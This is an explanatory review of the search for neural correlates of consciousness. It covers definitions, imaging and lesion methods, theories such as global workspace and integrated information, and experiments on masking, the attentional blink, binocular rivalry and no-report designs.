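# Neural correlates of consciousness: what brain imaging and brain damage show, and what they leave unexplained

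## What a neural correlate of consciousness is, and how imaging and brain damage are used to find one

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the smallest set of brain events jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience, or for being conscious at all. Consciousness here means experience, such as seeing a colour, hearing a voice, feeling pain or dreaming. It stops in dreamless sleep and under deep general anaesthesia. Neuroscientists look for its correlates mainly by recording brain activity while a person's experience changes and everything else stays as constant as possible, and by studying how damage to particular parts of the brain affects experience.

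Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a 1902 article in the journal *Science* that urged biologists to study consciousness as a biological problem. The present research programme began when Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990) that the time was ripe to study its neural basis. They assumed that, at any moment, some of the active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness and others do not. They asked how the neurons involved in each differ in location, type, connections and firing. Researchers still ask this question, but Crick and Koch's own answer, synchronised firing at roughly 40 to 70 cycles per second, has not lasted.

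The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Its occipital lobe, at the back, receives signals from the eyes. The temporal lobes lie at the sides and the parietal lobes towards the top and rear. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, is linked to planning, working memory and decision-making. The thalamus lies deep beneath the cortex and exchanges signals with nearly all of it. The brainstem, below the thalamus, helps keep the cortex awake.

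### Why "minimal" and why "sufficient"

Crick and Koch deliberately left consciousness undefined because they thought any formal definition would mislead until people understood the problem better. The usual definition of a correlate came later. In *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) take it from Koch's 2004 work, defining a correlate as the "minimal" set of neural events that are together "sufficient" for one particular experience, provided the brain has whatever else it needs to work.

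In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2000) defines a brain system N as a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) if, under conditions C, each relevant state of N is sufficient for a corresponding state of consciousness, and no smaller part of N would also be sufficient.

He asked for sufficiency and not necessity because the brain may be able to produce the same experience in more than one way. Suppose activity in either system M or system N is enough for pain, and each can occur without the other. Then neither is necessary for pain, but it would be odd to deny that both are correlates of it.

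If sufficiency were the only requirement, the whole brain would count as the correlate of every experience, because its total state is sufficient for everything its owner is experiencing. The definition therefore includes the word "minimal", to exclude anything that could be removed without losing sufficiency. But if many cells carry the same information redundantly, each small group of them would qualify as a separate NCC. Chalmers suggests treating these groups as a single correlate wherever their activity always rises and falls together.

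Conditions C are needed because the correlate depends on a working brain around it. Hardly anyone believes that a piece of cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would support any experience. Researchers call such needs enabling conditions, and they include a blood supply and the arousal that the brainstem provides. Crick and Koch compared the belief that consciousness resides in the brainstem's arousal system to the belief that the characteristic part of a television set is its electrical supply.

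Chalmers proposed that C should cover a normally functioning brain, including one that receives strange stimuli or limited electrical stimulation. The strange stimuli matter because in ordinary viewing the retina, the first visual areas and the later ones all change with what a person sees, each driving the next. Only an unusual input can make them change separately. He excluded brain damage from C, which matters for the study of patients.

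### Contents, states and two senses of "conscious"

A content correlate is brain activity that determines what a person is conscious of, such as a face rather than a house. A state correlate determines whether the person is conscious at all. Chalmers set a stricter test for content correlates, requiring the activity to represent what the person experiences. Cells that respond to horizontal lines, and that fire when a person experiences horizontal lines, pass this test. An arbitrary pattern that only accompanied the experience would fail it, and would not help researchers predict experiences they had not yet tested.

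The neural correlates of a person's global state of consciousness and of its particular contents may lie in different places. Chalmers thought it plausible that the state depends on the thalamus and its interactions with the cortex, and that the contents depend on the cortex. The two are not independent, however, because this state sets the conditions under which particular contents can occur, as Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

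The word "conscious" also has two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to see red or taste pineapple. *Consciousness in the Brain* (Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet, 2026) defines access consciousness as the availability of information for reasoning, voluntary action and report. The two usually occur together. But a reader absorbed in a novel may suddenly notice that a clock has been ticking for some time. If she heard the ticking before she noticed it, she had phenomenal consciousness of it without full access. Some people find it obvious that she did hear it, while others think the experience began when she noticed it.

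The disagreement affects what researchers should look for. According to Overgaard (2017), in *The Status and Future of Consciousness Research*, Ned Block, the philosopher who drew the distinction, proposed that there may be two correlates: early activity towards the back of the brain for phenomenal consciousness, and later activity involving prefrontal cortex for access.

Experimenters cannot observe an experience directly, so they rely on what people say and do. Many ask for a report, sometimes on a graded scale that runs from no experience to a clear image. Others prefer an objective test, in which the person must choose between alternatives and the score shows whether the person picked up the information. Overgaard objects that a correct choice counts as a sign of experience only if somebody has first matched such choices to reports, so the objective test also has the weaknesses of reports.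 Chalmers made the more basic point that no experiment can verify the criteria for ascribing consciousness, because the experimenter needs those criteria to interpret the result.

### What the recording methods measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by delivering more oxygenated blood than the neurons need. The scanner can detect this change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. Scans usually resolve details a few millimetres across, and *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* puts the best attainable resolution below one millimetre, but the blood response is slow. It peaks 3 to 6 seconds after neural activity begins, according to *Brain-computer interface*, whereas Crick and Koch guessed that a person needs only 50 to 250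 milliseconds to become conscious of something simple. An fMRI scan can therefore show that two areas took part in seeing a face without showing which was active first.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, which large populations of neurons produce when they act together. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields that the same kind of activity produces. Both follow events to the millisecond. Their spatial detail is coarser, in the range of centimetres for EEG and millimetres for MEG, as *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* reports. Stockart and colleagues explain that locating the source is hard because different arrangements of activity inside the head can produce an identical pattern at the scalp. Both methods are also poor at detecting activity deep in the brain.

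Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this. Surgeons implant them in some people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and the patients may agree to do experiments during their stay. According to Stockart and colleagues, an ordinary contact records from about 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex and a microelectrode contact from 50 to 200 micrometres. Fine wires can pick up single neurons. The signal-to-noise ratio is ten to a hundred times higher than at the scalp, with the same precision in time. But coverage is patchy because doctors choose the sites for medical reasons, and the occipital and parietal lobes often get few electrodes. Another limitation is that the patients' brains are epileptic.

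These limits matter most when a study finds no difference in brain activity. Both fMRI and EEG can miss a brief response in a small group of neurons, so such a result is weak evidence that no difference exists.

### Comparing seen with unseen

Most studies of content correlates use the contrastive method, which compares brain activity when a person consciously perceives a stimulus with activity when the same stimulus goes unperceived. An experimenter might show a picture so faint that people see it only about half the time, or quickly follow a picture with a second image that hides it. Because the same picture reaches the eye in both conditions, the comparison should cancel out brain activity that occurs whether or not the person sees it.

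In a hypothetical experiment, a volunteer is shown the same faint face 200 times. She reports seeing a face on 100 trials and nothing on the other 100. A region of her cortex, R, is active on 90 of the trials where she reports a face and 20 of the trials where she reports nothing. So when R is active, she reports a face 82% of the time (90 of 110 trials), and when R is inactive, she reports nothing 89% of the time (80 of 90 trials). R's activity alone therefore predicts her reports fairly well.

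Is R an NCC? Taken at face value, the 20 unseen trials with activity in R count against it, since that activity was not sufficient for seeing the face. (The 10 seen trials without it show only that R was not necessary, which the definition permits.) The experimenter might reply that the measure of activity was too crude to separate one pattern in R from another, or that on some of those 20 trials the volunteer had a glimpse and was too cautious to say so. But even a perfect split, 100% against 0%, would leave several explanations standing:

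- Activity in R is the correlate of her seeing the face, or part of it.
- R was already in a favourable state before the face appeared. Aru and colleagues describe an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the head sometimes made people see a flash of light. The chance of a flash differed by 15% between opposite phases of a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second, and the relevant phase came before the pulse.
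- She was paying more attention on the seen trials, which both helped her to see the face and raised activity in R.
- R stores a memory of what she has just seen. Some neurons in the inner part of the temporal lobe fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and stay silent otherwise, an almost perfect match. Yet people who have lost this tissue still have moment-to-moment experience, and lack only the later memory.
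- R takes part in judging that a face was there and in preparing the answer.
- She was simply better at the task on the seen trials. Aru and colleagues cite a 2006 study that equalised accuracy between the conditions, after which the usual widespread frontal and parietal difference shrank to one part of the prefrontal cortex.

Aru and colleagues divide the rival explanations into prerequisites of conscious perception and consequences of it. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, restate a similar division that de Graaf and other colleagues published in 2012, and call what remains the neural substrate of the experience. If consciousness has a function, the contrast between conscious and unconscious perception will always include consequences, because whatever only conscious perception makes possible will appear in it.

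Activity that precedes or follows every experience, whatever its content, is easy to rule out by changing the stimulus, because it should appear with faces, sounds and smells alike. Activity that accompanies only one kind of content is much harder to separate from the experience itself. De Graaf and Sack imagine a man who is reminded of a lost friend whenever he sees a picture of a beach. The pictures always bring up the same emotions and memories, which are specific to beaches and to him but are not part of seeing a beach.

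This problem probably explains some of the disagreement in the field. Aru and colleagues found that in some studies, brain activity on seen and unseen trials first differed at stimulus onset or about 100 milliseconds later, and in others only after 300 milliseconds. These studies may not conflict if the early differences are prerequisites for consciousness or the late ones are consequences of it. Experimenters have since tried to remove the need for a report from the task, in what they call no-report paradigms.

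### What brain damage can show

Recording shows that brain activity and experience occur together, but showing that experience depends on the activity requires interfering with the brain. Lesions, or areas of damage, caused by strokes, tumours, injuries or surgery provide that interference, which is their great advantage over recording. If people with damage to area X reliably lose function Y, and the damage caused the loss, then damage to X is enough to impair Y. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that this does not mean only damage to X can impair Y.

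If damage impairs task A but spares task B, A may just be the harder task. Researchers therefore value a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs A and spares B, while damage in another impairs B and spares A. Chalmers discusses a well-known pair of cases. A patient known as D.F. could not consciously identify a vertical slot but could easily post an envelope through it. People with optic ataxia can identify an object but fail to act on it correctly. The damage was in different visual pathways, and the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that conscious vision is associated with the pathway that runs into the temporal lobe.

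Redundancy, recovery and lesion size all weaken such inferences. If either of two systems is sufficient for an experience, destroying one will leave the experience intact, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the lost system had nothing to do with it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* asks whether a damaged area should still be called "necessary" if the deficit lasts only until surviving circuits adapt. It adds that lasting deficits tend to come from very large lesions, in which it is hard to tell which part of the damage mattered.

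Damage to one area can also reduce activity in a distant, healthy area that relies on it for input. Neurologists call this diaschisis, a concept that *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* traces to the neurologist von Monakow. A patient may then lose a function even though the tissue that supports it is intact.

Chalmers concluded that lesion studies are "methodologically dangerous" in the search for NCCs. Injury rewires the brain, so activity that was sufficient for an experience before the injury may not be sufficient after it. A cut just downstream of a true correlate could also abolish the experience without changing the correlate's activity. He accepted lesions as indirect evidence, to be judged case by case. That seems right, but preserved experience can be more informative than lost experience. If an experience is lost,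 the damaged area may have been the correlate, an enabling condition or a source of input to another area. If the experience survives, the area was not necessary for it, provided that the damage was complete, affected both sides of the brain and was too recent for much reorganisation. The area may still have been one of several sufficient systems.

### Coma, vegetative state and minimally conscious state

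After severe brain injury, doctors use behaviour to distinguish three conditions in which signs of consciousness are absent or inconsistent. A person in a coma has closed eyes and cannot be woken. In the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the eyes open and reflexes persist, but the person shows no behavioural sign of awareness. A person in the minimally conscious state shows such signs inconsistently but reproducibly, for example by following a command on some occasions but not others.

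Researchers looking for the state correlate often compare these patients with healthy people, or wakefulness with deep sleep and anaesthesia. These comparisons have the same problem as comparing seen and unseen faces, because people who are awake also think, remember and form intentions. Overgaard adds that patients are especially hard to compare because most have many different lesions and extensive brain reorganisation, and some whom doctors class as vegetative turn out to be conscious.

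### Four theories

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a recent review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Four of these approaches have shaped much of the experimental work.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). According to the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections broadcasts it across the brain. Prefrontal cortex is central to that network. The broadcast begins with ignition, a sudden, late and widespread activation.

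Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which began with Giulio Tononi, start from the character of experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it. They identify consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect power over itself, a quantity they write as Φ (phi). They expect the contents of human consciousness to depend on a posterior hot zone of temporal, parietal and occipital cortex.

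Recurrent processing theory, associated mainly with Victor Lamme, divides visual processing into an unconscious first sweep of signals from lower to higher areas and the feedback that follows. According to the theory, experience arises when higher and lower sensory areas keep exchanging signals, and frontal areas support judgments and reports about the experience.

According to higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that it is having that perception. On this view, when someone looks at a painting, the visual cortex may represent patches of red and green, but the person consciously experiences the painting only when the brain also forms a second representation, roughly "I am seeing a painting". Many proponents expect to find this second representation in the prefrontal cortex.

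Supporters of different theories interpret the same data differently. If the invented region R lay in prefrontal cortex, a supporter of GNWT could take its activity on 90% of seen trials as a trace of the broadcast that makes the face conscious. A supporter of recurrent processing theory would attribute it to the volunteer's judgement and answer.

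## Seen and unseen images in the scanner: masking and binocular rivalry

Much of the evidence on whether prefrontal cortex takes part in conscious seeing comes from two techniques that change what a person sees while changing the picture little or not at all. In masking, images flashed just before or after a picture keep people from seeing it. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and the person sees first one and then the other, in alternation. Early studies using both techniques linked conscious seeing to activity in frontal and parietal cortex, but much of that activity disappeared when experimenters stopped asking people to report what they saw.

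### Masked words

People can read a word that appears for 29 milliseconds on an empty screen. If a jumble of shapes, called a mask, fills the same spot immediately before and after the word, they see only the jumble. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, showed volunteers a continuous stream of masks and blank screens with four-letter French nouns inserted. The words were visible when they appeared between two blanks, but became invisible when the experimenters reordered the same screens so that masks came directly before and after each word. To isolate the brain's response to the words, they subtracted its response to streams with the same masks and blanks but no words.

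The volunteers noticed 90.2% of the visible words and 0.7% of the masked ones, and they reported a word on 0.2% of trials that had none. Between them, they named only one masked word. Later they thought they recognised 7.1% of the masked words and 6.0% of words that had never appeared. Finally, the experimenters told them that a stream contained a hidden word and asked them to pick it from two candidates. They scored 52.9%, which did not differ reliably from the 50% expected from guessing.

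The masked words still activated part of the brain's reading system. In 15 people, fMRI showed responses in visual areas of the left hemisphere, in the left fusiform gyrus (a ridge on the underside of the brain that includes an area responsive to written words) and in a small patch at the back of the left frontal lobe. In the visual areas, the response was 19.0% as strong as the response to visible words, compared with 8.6% in the fusiform gyrus and 5.2% in the frontal patch. Visible words also activated parietal cortex, prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Dehaene and colleagues detected no response to masked words in these areas.

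Researchers used EEG recordings from 12 other volunteers to time the brain's responses to the words. An event-related potential is the average of many EEG recordings lined up on the moment a stimulus appears, so unrelated activity cancels out. Researchers name its waves by polarity and order, so the P1 is the first positive wave and the N1 is the first negative one. The P1 peaked 164 milliseconds after a visible word. After a masked word, it peaked at 180 milliseconds and was about 23% as large. The next wave, at about 250 milliseconds, was only 8% as large for masked words. Visible words then produced a broad positive wave that peaked at 476 milliseconds, but masked words did not.

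Another experiment, with ten people, tested whether the weak response carried information about which word was shown. A masked word such as "radio" came just before a visible one, which the volunteers had to classify as natural or man-made. They answered faster when the two words were the same, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case. The left fusiform gyrus also responded less to a repeated word, even when the case changed, so it was responding to the identity of the unseen letters, not just their shapes.

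So a region can represent a word precisely enough to distinguish it from others without the person seeing it. That rules out the simplest kind of content correlate, in which any activity that represents the content is enough for the experience. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that experience might depend on the strength of the activity or its spread to distant areas. Their data could not show which mattered, because visible words produced activity that was both stronger and more widespread.

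The missing prefrontal response is weaker evidence than it may seem. At the back of the frontal lobe, the response to masked words had already fallen to about a twentieth of its normal strength, and a slightly larger drop would have made it undetectable. The conditions also differed physically, since masks bordered the word in one and blanks in the other, and Stockart and colleagues list such differences in timing as a possible confound. The volunteers were also told to name each word silently, which they could do only for words they saw. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged that some of the added activity probably came from this naming.

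### The attentional blink and ignition

Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, argue for experiments in which an identical input sometimes leads to one percept and sometimes to another. The attentional blink makes this possible. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it follows within about half a second, apparently because they are still dealing with the first. (Whether attention and awareness can come apart more generally is a question that neurologists study in patients with spatial neglect.)

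Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene used the blink in a 2005 EEG study. The first target was a string such as OXXO. The second, a number word such as CINQ (French for "five"), came three or eight screens later. Participants then rated the word's visibility on a scale from nothing to everything. At the short delay, the same word in the same stream was sometimes fully visible and sometimes not visible at all, with few ratings in between. Dehaene (2026) still presents this pattern in lectures as evidence that conscious perception is all or nothing.

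Unseen words in the attentional blink produced a normal P1 and N1. The responses to seen and unseen words diverged only at about 270 milliseconds, after which several waves appeared for seen words alone. A word can therefore go unseen even when the early response is intact. The 2001 study could have suggested that words go unseen because too little signal gets through, since masking had weakened the response from the start.

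In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007), Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene varied the gap between target and mask in small steps. People began to see the target when the gap exceeded about 50 milliseconds. In the first 250 milliseconds, occipital and temporal cortex processed the target extensively whether or not people saw it. From about 300 milliseconds, activity spread over frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, and this activity rose abruptly at the same gap at which people began to report seeing the target. Del Cul and colleagues concluded that this late stage can serve as a marker of consciousness.

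Supporters of GNWT explain the pattern by ignition. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity up through the sensory areas. If the wave is strong enough, and the neurons with long-range connections are not already processing something else, those neurons excite one another and send signals back to the sensory areas. The sensory areas then respond more strongly, which excites the long-range neurons further. This loop either sustains itself or dies out, with no stable state in between. Ignition would explain why the activity comes late and spreads widely, and why people in the blink experiment rarely gave middling ratings. Supporters also expected another burst of activity when a stimulus disappears, a prediction that a large preregistered experiment later tested.

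The usual sign of ignition in EEG is the P3b (often called the P3 or P300), a positive wave that is largest over the top and rear of the head and typically peaks 300 to 600 milliseconds after a stimulus. Psychologists had known about the wave for decades and linked it to updating memory when something relevant to a task occurs. In nearly all the early experiments on consciousness, the stimulus that people saw or missed was also the one they had to answer questions about.

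Other work has also cast doubt on the all-or-nothing pattern. Overgaard cites a 2016 MEG study he co-authored, in which occipital activity before 300 milliseconds predicted graded changes in what people saw. The sharp split seen in attentional blink experiments may therefore depend partly on the blink itself, or on the use of words, which people tend either to read or not.

### Binocular rivalry

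If one eye receives a picture of a face and the other a house, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, with patchy mixtures in between. Because the pictures themselves don't change, rivalry avoids the physical differences that complicate masking. It also lets researchers compare one experience with another, rather than with no experience, as in masking.

An older explanation was that the two eyes compete, through cells early in the visual system that each receive input from only one eye. Logothetis, Leopold and Sheinberg (1996), in *What is rivalling during binocular rivalry?*, tested this by rapidly swapping the two pictures between the eyes. If the eyes were competing, the visible picture should have changed with every swap. But people kept seeing one picture through several swaps, so at least under these conditions the competition is between interpretations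 of the scene.

In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis trained monkeys to report which of two striped patterns they were seeing, and recorded from single neurons to find where in the brain activity follows the percept. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, and then pass to V2, V4 and on to the temporal lobe. In V1 and V2, only about one cell in five changed its firing when the percept changed. In V4 about two in five did, and some of these fired most when the monkey could not see the pattern they normally responded to most strongly. In 1997 David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis recorded further along, in the temporal lobe, using pictures of objects such as animals and faces. There, about nine cells in ten fired only when the monkey reported seeing the picture they responded to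 most strongly.

Logothetis (1998) emphasised that many cells in the early visual areas keep firing in response to a picture the animal does not see. Their firing is evidently not enough for an experience of the picture. The temporal cells are a far better candidate for the correlate, and they meet Chalmers's requirement that a content correlate represent what the person experiences. The percept could still be determined elsewhere, since cells that receive their input from the true correlate would track the percept just as closely.

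Two human studies from 1998 extended the result. In one, Frank Tong and colleagues showed a face to one eye and a house to the other while scanning two brain areas: the fusiform face area, which responds most strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds most strongly to buildings and scenes. When people reported a switch from house to face, activity rose in the face area and fell in the place area, and the reverse happened when they reported a switch to the house. The changes were as large as when the experimenters actually replaced one picture with the other. So hardly any trace of the competing picture remained in the fMRI signal by this stage of processing.

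Erik Lumer and colleagues studied the moments when perception switched. They showed a face to one eye and a moving grating to the other, and volunteers pressed a key at each change. For comparison, the volunteers also watched a film in which the two images alternated at the same times. Subtracting brain activity during the film from activity during rivalry should remove whatever accompanies any change in perception, including the key press, and leave the activity that produces a spontaneous switch. Several frontal and parietal areas, mostly in the right hemisphere, were more active during rivalry than during the film. Many researchers took this as a sign that frontal cortex helps select what people see.

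Human scans and monkey recordings differ on the early visual system. Polonsky, Blake and colleagues, in *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, found that the fMRI signal in V1 fluctuated strongly with the percept, whereas few of the monkey cells had. Wilcke (2009) lists later studies that found such changes even in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. One possible reason for the difference is that blood flow depends on the signals arriving in an area as well as on the firing of its cells. V1 receives much feedback from higher areas, and that feedback could change with the percept while most V1 cells fire as before. A correlation between the percept and the fMRI signal in V1 therefore does not show that V1 determines the percept.

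### The report confound

In all these experiments, people or monkeys who saw something also had to judge it, remember it briefly and prepare an answer. Researchers call the risk of mistaking this work for the experience itself the report confound. They call the judging and remembering "post-perceptual" processing. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, an article from Michael Pitts's group, prefers "post-perceptual" to "consequence" because conscious perception may occur without any such processing following it, and a simple change of task can remove the processing.

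Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014) made that change in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*. Their volunteers watched a ring of red disks and pressed a key when one of them dimmed. Inside the ring was a grid of short white lines, which sometimes lined up to form a square. The display was the same in all three phases of the experiment. In the first phase, the experimenters did not mention the squares, and 16 of the 32 people did not notice them, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. A questionnaire then alerted everyone to the possibility of shapes. In the second phase, the task was unchanged, but everyone noticed the squares. In the third phase, the volunteers had to watch the grid for diamonds, so the shapes now mattered to the task.

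The table gives the extra voltage that squares produced, compared with random arrangements of lines, in the P3b period.

| Group | Phase | Noticed the squares | Shapes mattered to the task | Extra voltage (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice at first | 1 | No | No | 0.04 |
| Did not notice at first | 2 | Yes | No | 0.23 |
| Did not notice at first | 3 | Yes | Yes | 3.06 |
| Noticed from the start | 1 | Yes | No | −0.07 |
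| Noticed from the start | 2 | Yes | No | 0.34 |
| Noticed from the start | 3 | Yes | Yes | 4.10 |

The wave changed a lot when people had to use the squares, but not reliably when they only noticed them. The volunteers had been looking for dim disks around the edge, so the wave might have been missing because their attention was elsewhere. To test this, Pitts and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 people, in which shapes and coloured patches appeared one at a time in the same place. Shapes raised the voltage by 4.41 microvolts when people were judging shapes and by 0.13 when they were judging colours. In a third experiment, the wave was larger the more a shape resembled the target, from 3.14 microvolts for the least similar shapes to 10.51 for the target itself, although all the shapes were easy to see.

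Fast oscillations at 30 to 40 cycles per second, close to the rhythm that Crick and Koch had once hoped would help explain consciousness, followed much the same pattern in the first two experiments. They were strong when the shapes mattered to the task, but when the shapes did not matter, they were absent in the first experiment and barely detectable in the second.

Michael Cohen and colleagues obtained a similar result with masking in 2020. They showed people pictures of animals and objects, varying the timing of the masks to make the pictures visible or invisible. People reported what they saw in half of the experiment and just watched in the other half. Visible pictures produced a robust P3b when people had to report and none when they did not. Comparisons that rely on reports may lead researchers to overestimate how much of the brain supports conscious perception (Cohen, 2024).

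It matters which part of reporting produces the late positive wave. Ye and Lyu (2019), in *Later Positivity Reflects Post-perceptual Processes*, had people delay their reports, and the wave changed between 650 and 850 milliseconds. Pressing a key is probably not the main cause. In a hearing experiment, *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* (2019), the wave still accompanied awareness of a sound when the experimenters controlled for the key press. But the listeners still had to decide whether they had heard anything, and that decision could have produced the wave.

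An earlier signal, the visual awareness negativity, has held up better. It is a negative wave over the back of the head that begins around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus. Shafto and Pitts (2015) recount that in the experiment with the squares, it appeared whenever people saw the squares, whether or not they mattered to the task. Ye and Lyu found that delaying the report did not affect it. Supporters of recurrent processing theory take the wave as a sign of the feedback within visual cortex that they identify with experience. Supporters of GNWT can accept these data and reply that it reflects preconscious processing, which prepares the content for broadcast but does not yet make it conscious.

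The results still count against GNWT. A correlate of consciousness need not be necessary for it, so a wave that is missing from some experiences could be part of the correlate of others, but GNWT claims that nothing becomes conscious without a broadcast. If the P3b is the mark of the broadcast, people should not be able to see squares without it. Supporters can give up the P3b as a marker and keep ignition, but then they need another marker. They can also question whether the volunteers consciously saw the squares each time, because the questionnaire came only after 240 squares had appeared, and someone who noticed many of them may have missed others. But missed squares cannot easily explain why the extra voltage stayed below a tenth of its later size in people who noticed squares frequently.

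*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (Hense, Peters and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent experiment of this kind, which complicates the idea that only early activity matters. Participants counted black rectangles crossing a screen. From time to time, 32 bright lines appeared in the background and formed a schematic face. The final analysis covered 32 people who knew nothing about the lines and did not notice them, 23 who expected lines and saw only lines, and 30 who expected a face and saw one. The lines were irrelevant to the counting in all three groups.

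Compared with seeing nothing, seeing the lines went with a negative wave at the back of the head from 190 to 315 milliseconds, and with no late positive activity. Compared with seeing only lines, seeing a face went with a further negative wave on the right side from 233 to 350 milliseconds, then positive activity between about 380 and 550 milliseconds. Awareness made no difference at the electrode where researchers usually measure the P3b. Hense and colleagues conclude that the correlates change with the level of detail in an experience. The late positive activity might belong to the experience of a face, or it might come from recognition, since the volunteers who saw a face had been waiting for one and probably noted when it appeared. Their counts of the rectangles were also off by 13% on average, compared with 9% among those who saw nothing, which suggests that the face drew some attention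 away from the counting. Hense and colleagues found no sign that counting accuracy accounted for the EEG differences.

### Rivalry without reports

Rivalry can also be studied without reports, because eye movements can reveal what a person sees. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If one eye receives a pattern that moves left and the other a pattern that moves right, the slow movement follows the direction the person currently sees. Stefan Frässle and colleagues used this reflex in a 2014 fMRI study, which *The No-Report Paradigm*, a 2022 review, describes in detail. They first confirmed that the eye movements matched what people reported. Then they compared runs in which people pressed keys to report what they saw with runs in which people only watched.

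As in Lumer's study, Frässle and colleagues subtracted the response to a playback from the response to rivalry. The usual frontal activity appeared when people reported switches with key presses, but nearly all of it disappeared during passive viewing. They concluded that frontal cortex takes part in introspection and action, and does not drive the changes in what people see. The result also suggests why Lumer's subtraction had not removed the effects of reporting. People pressed keys during the playback too, but real rivalry switches are often gradual and patchy, so deciding when one has happened takes more effort than noticing a clean change in a film.

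Overgaard's objection to objective tests also applies to eye movements, because researchers learned to interpret these movements by comparing them with volunteers' reports. But once researchers have established that link, volunteers can watch without answering questions, so the recording no longer includes the brain activity involved in answering.

According to a 2023 critique, *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the drop in frontal activity is hard to interpret. The comparison picks out activity at the moment of a switch, which may reflect starting the switch, noticing it or reacting to it. It does not measure activity representing what the person sees between switches. If some prefrontal neurons fired for leftward motion and others for rightward motion, a switch would exchange one group for the other and total activity might hardly change. Naber, who had taken part in Frässle's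 study, and Brascamp call for careful distinctions of this kind in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (2015).

### Prefrontal activity that survives

*Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2014) replied to Frässle that researchers who try to exclude the consequences of experience must take care not to exclude relevant evidence as well. To look for that evidence, Vishal Kapoor and other members of the group implanted electrode arrays in the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys, in a study published in 2022. They showed the monkeys patterns that moved in opposite directions in the two eyes. The animals made no reports, so the experimenters inferred what they saw from their eye movements. The electrodes picked up a kind of activity that the human scans could have missed. Many of the neurons followed the direction the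 animal was seeing, and a classifier could identify that direction from the activity of the recorded population.

Stockart and colleagues accept that animal studies of this kind show clear prefrontal contributions that fMRI and scalp EEG did not readily reveal. They also warn that such studies usually rest on about two animals, often trained for a long time with rewards, and that a monkey cannot describe its experience. Electrodes implanted in people have so far given less decisive results. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024), patients with such electrodes looked at striped patterns so faint that they saw them only some of the time. Fast activity in prefrontal cortex differed between seen and unseen patterns after about 230 milliseconds, earlier than the P3b. But the patients were reporting what they saw, so the difference could reflect the start of a judgement.

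*Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* (2018) reports a different pattern in single neurons, recorded in patients who watched rivalling pictures. Cells on the inner surface of the frontal lobe became active about two seconds before a switch in perception, whichever picture was about to appear. Cells in the inner part of the temporal lobe that responded more to one of the pictures became active about one second before the switch. Neither kind of activity preceded a change on the screen itself. The frontal activity came too early, and depended too little on the picture, to be a content correlate. It looks more like a prerequisite for a switch.

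There is also some evidence for ignition in people who don't have to report what they perceive. In 2021 Claire Sergent and colleagues played sounds close to the threshold of hearing to listeners who had no task. Starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, the same sound led to lasting brain activity on some trials and not on others. When the experimenters occasionally stopped and asked what was on a listener's mind, this late activity predicted whether the person had been conscious of the sound. It involved much the same network as explicit reports, except for frontal areas concerned with executive control. This supports the idea that ignition is a late, all-or-nothing event, but weakens the case that it requires the whole frontal part of the network.

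In 2019 Ned Block raised an objection to no-report experiments in general, arguing that removing the report does not remove thought. Someone in a scanner with nothing to do but watch a face turn into a house will probably notice the change, wonder about it and perhaps wait for the next one. The same may be true of a bored monkey. Prefrontal neurons that track the percept without any report could therefore reflect the animal's thoughts about the percept. Block proposed looking for changes in experience that do not provoke thought, an approach he called a no-cognition paradigm.

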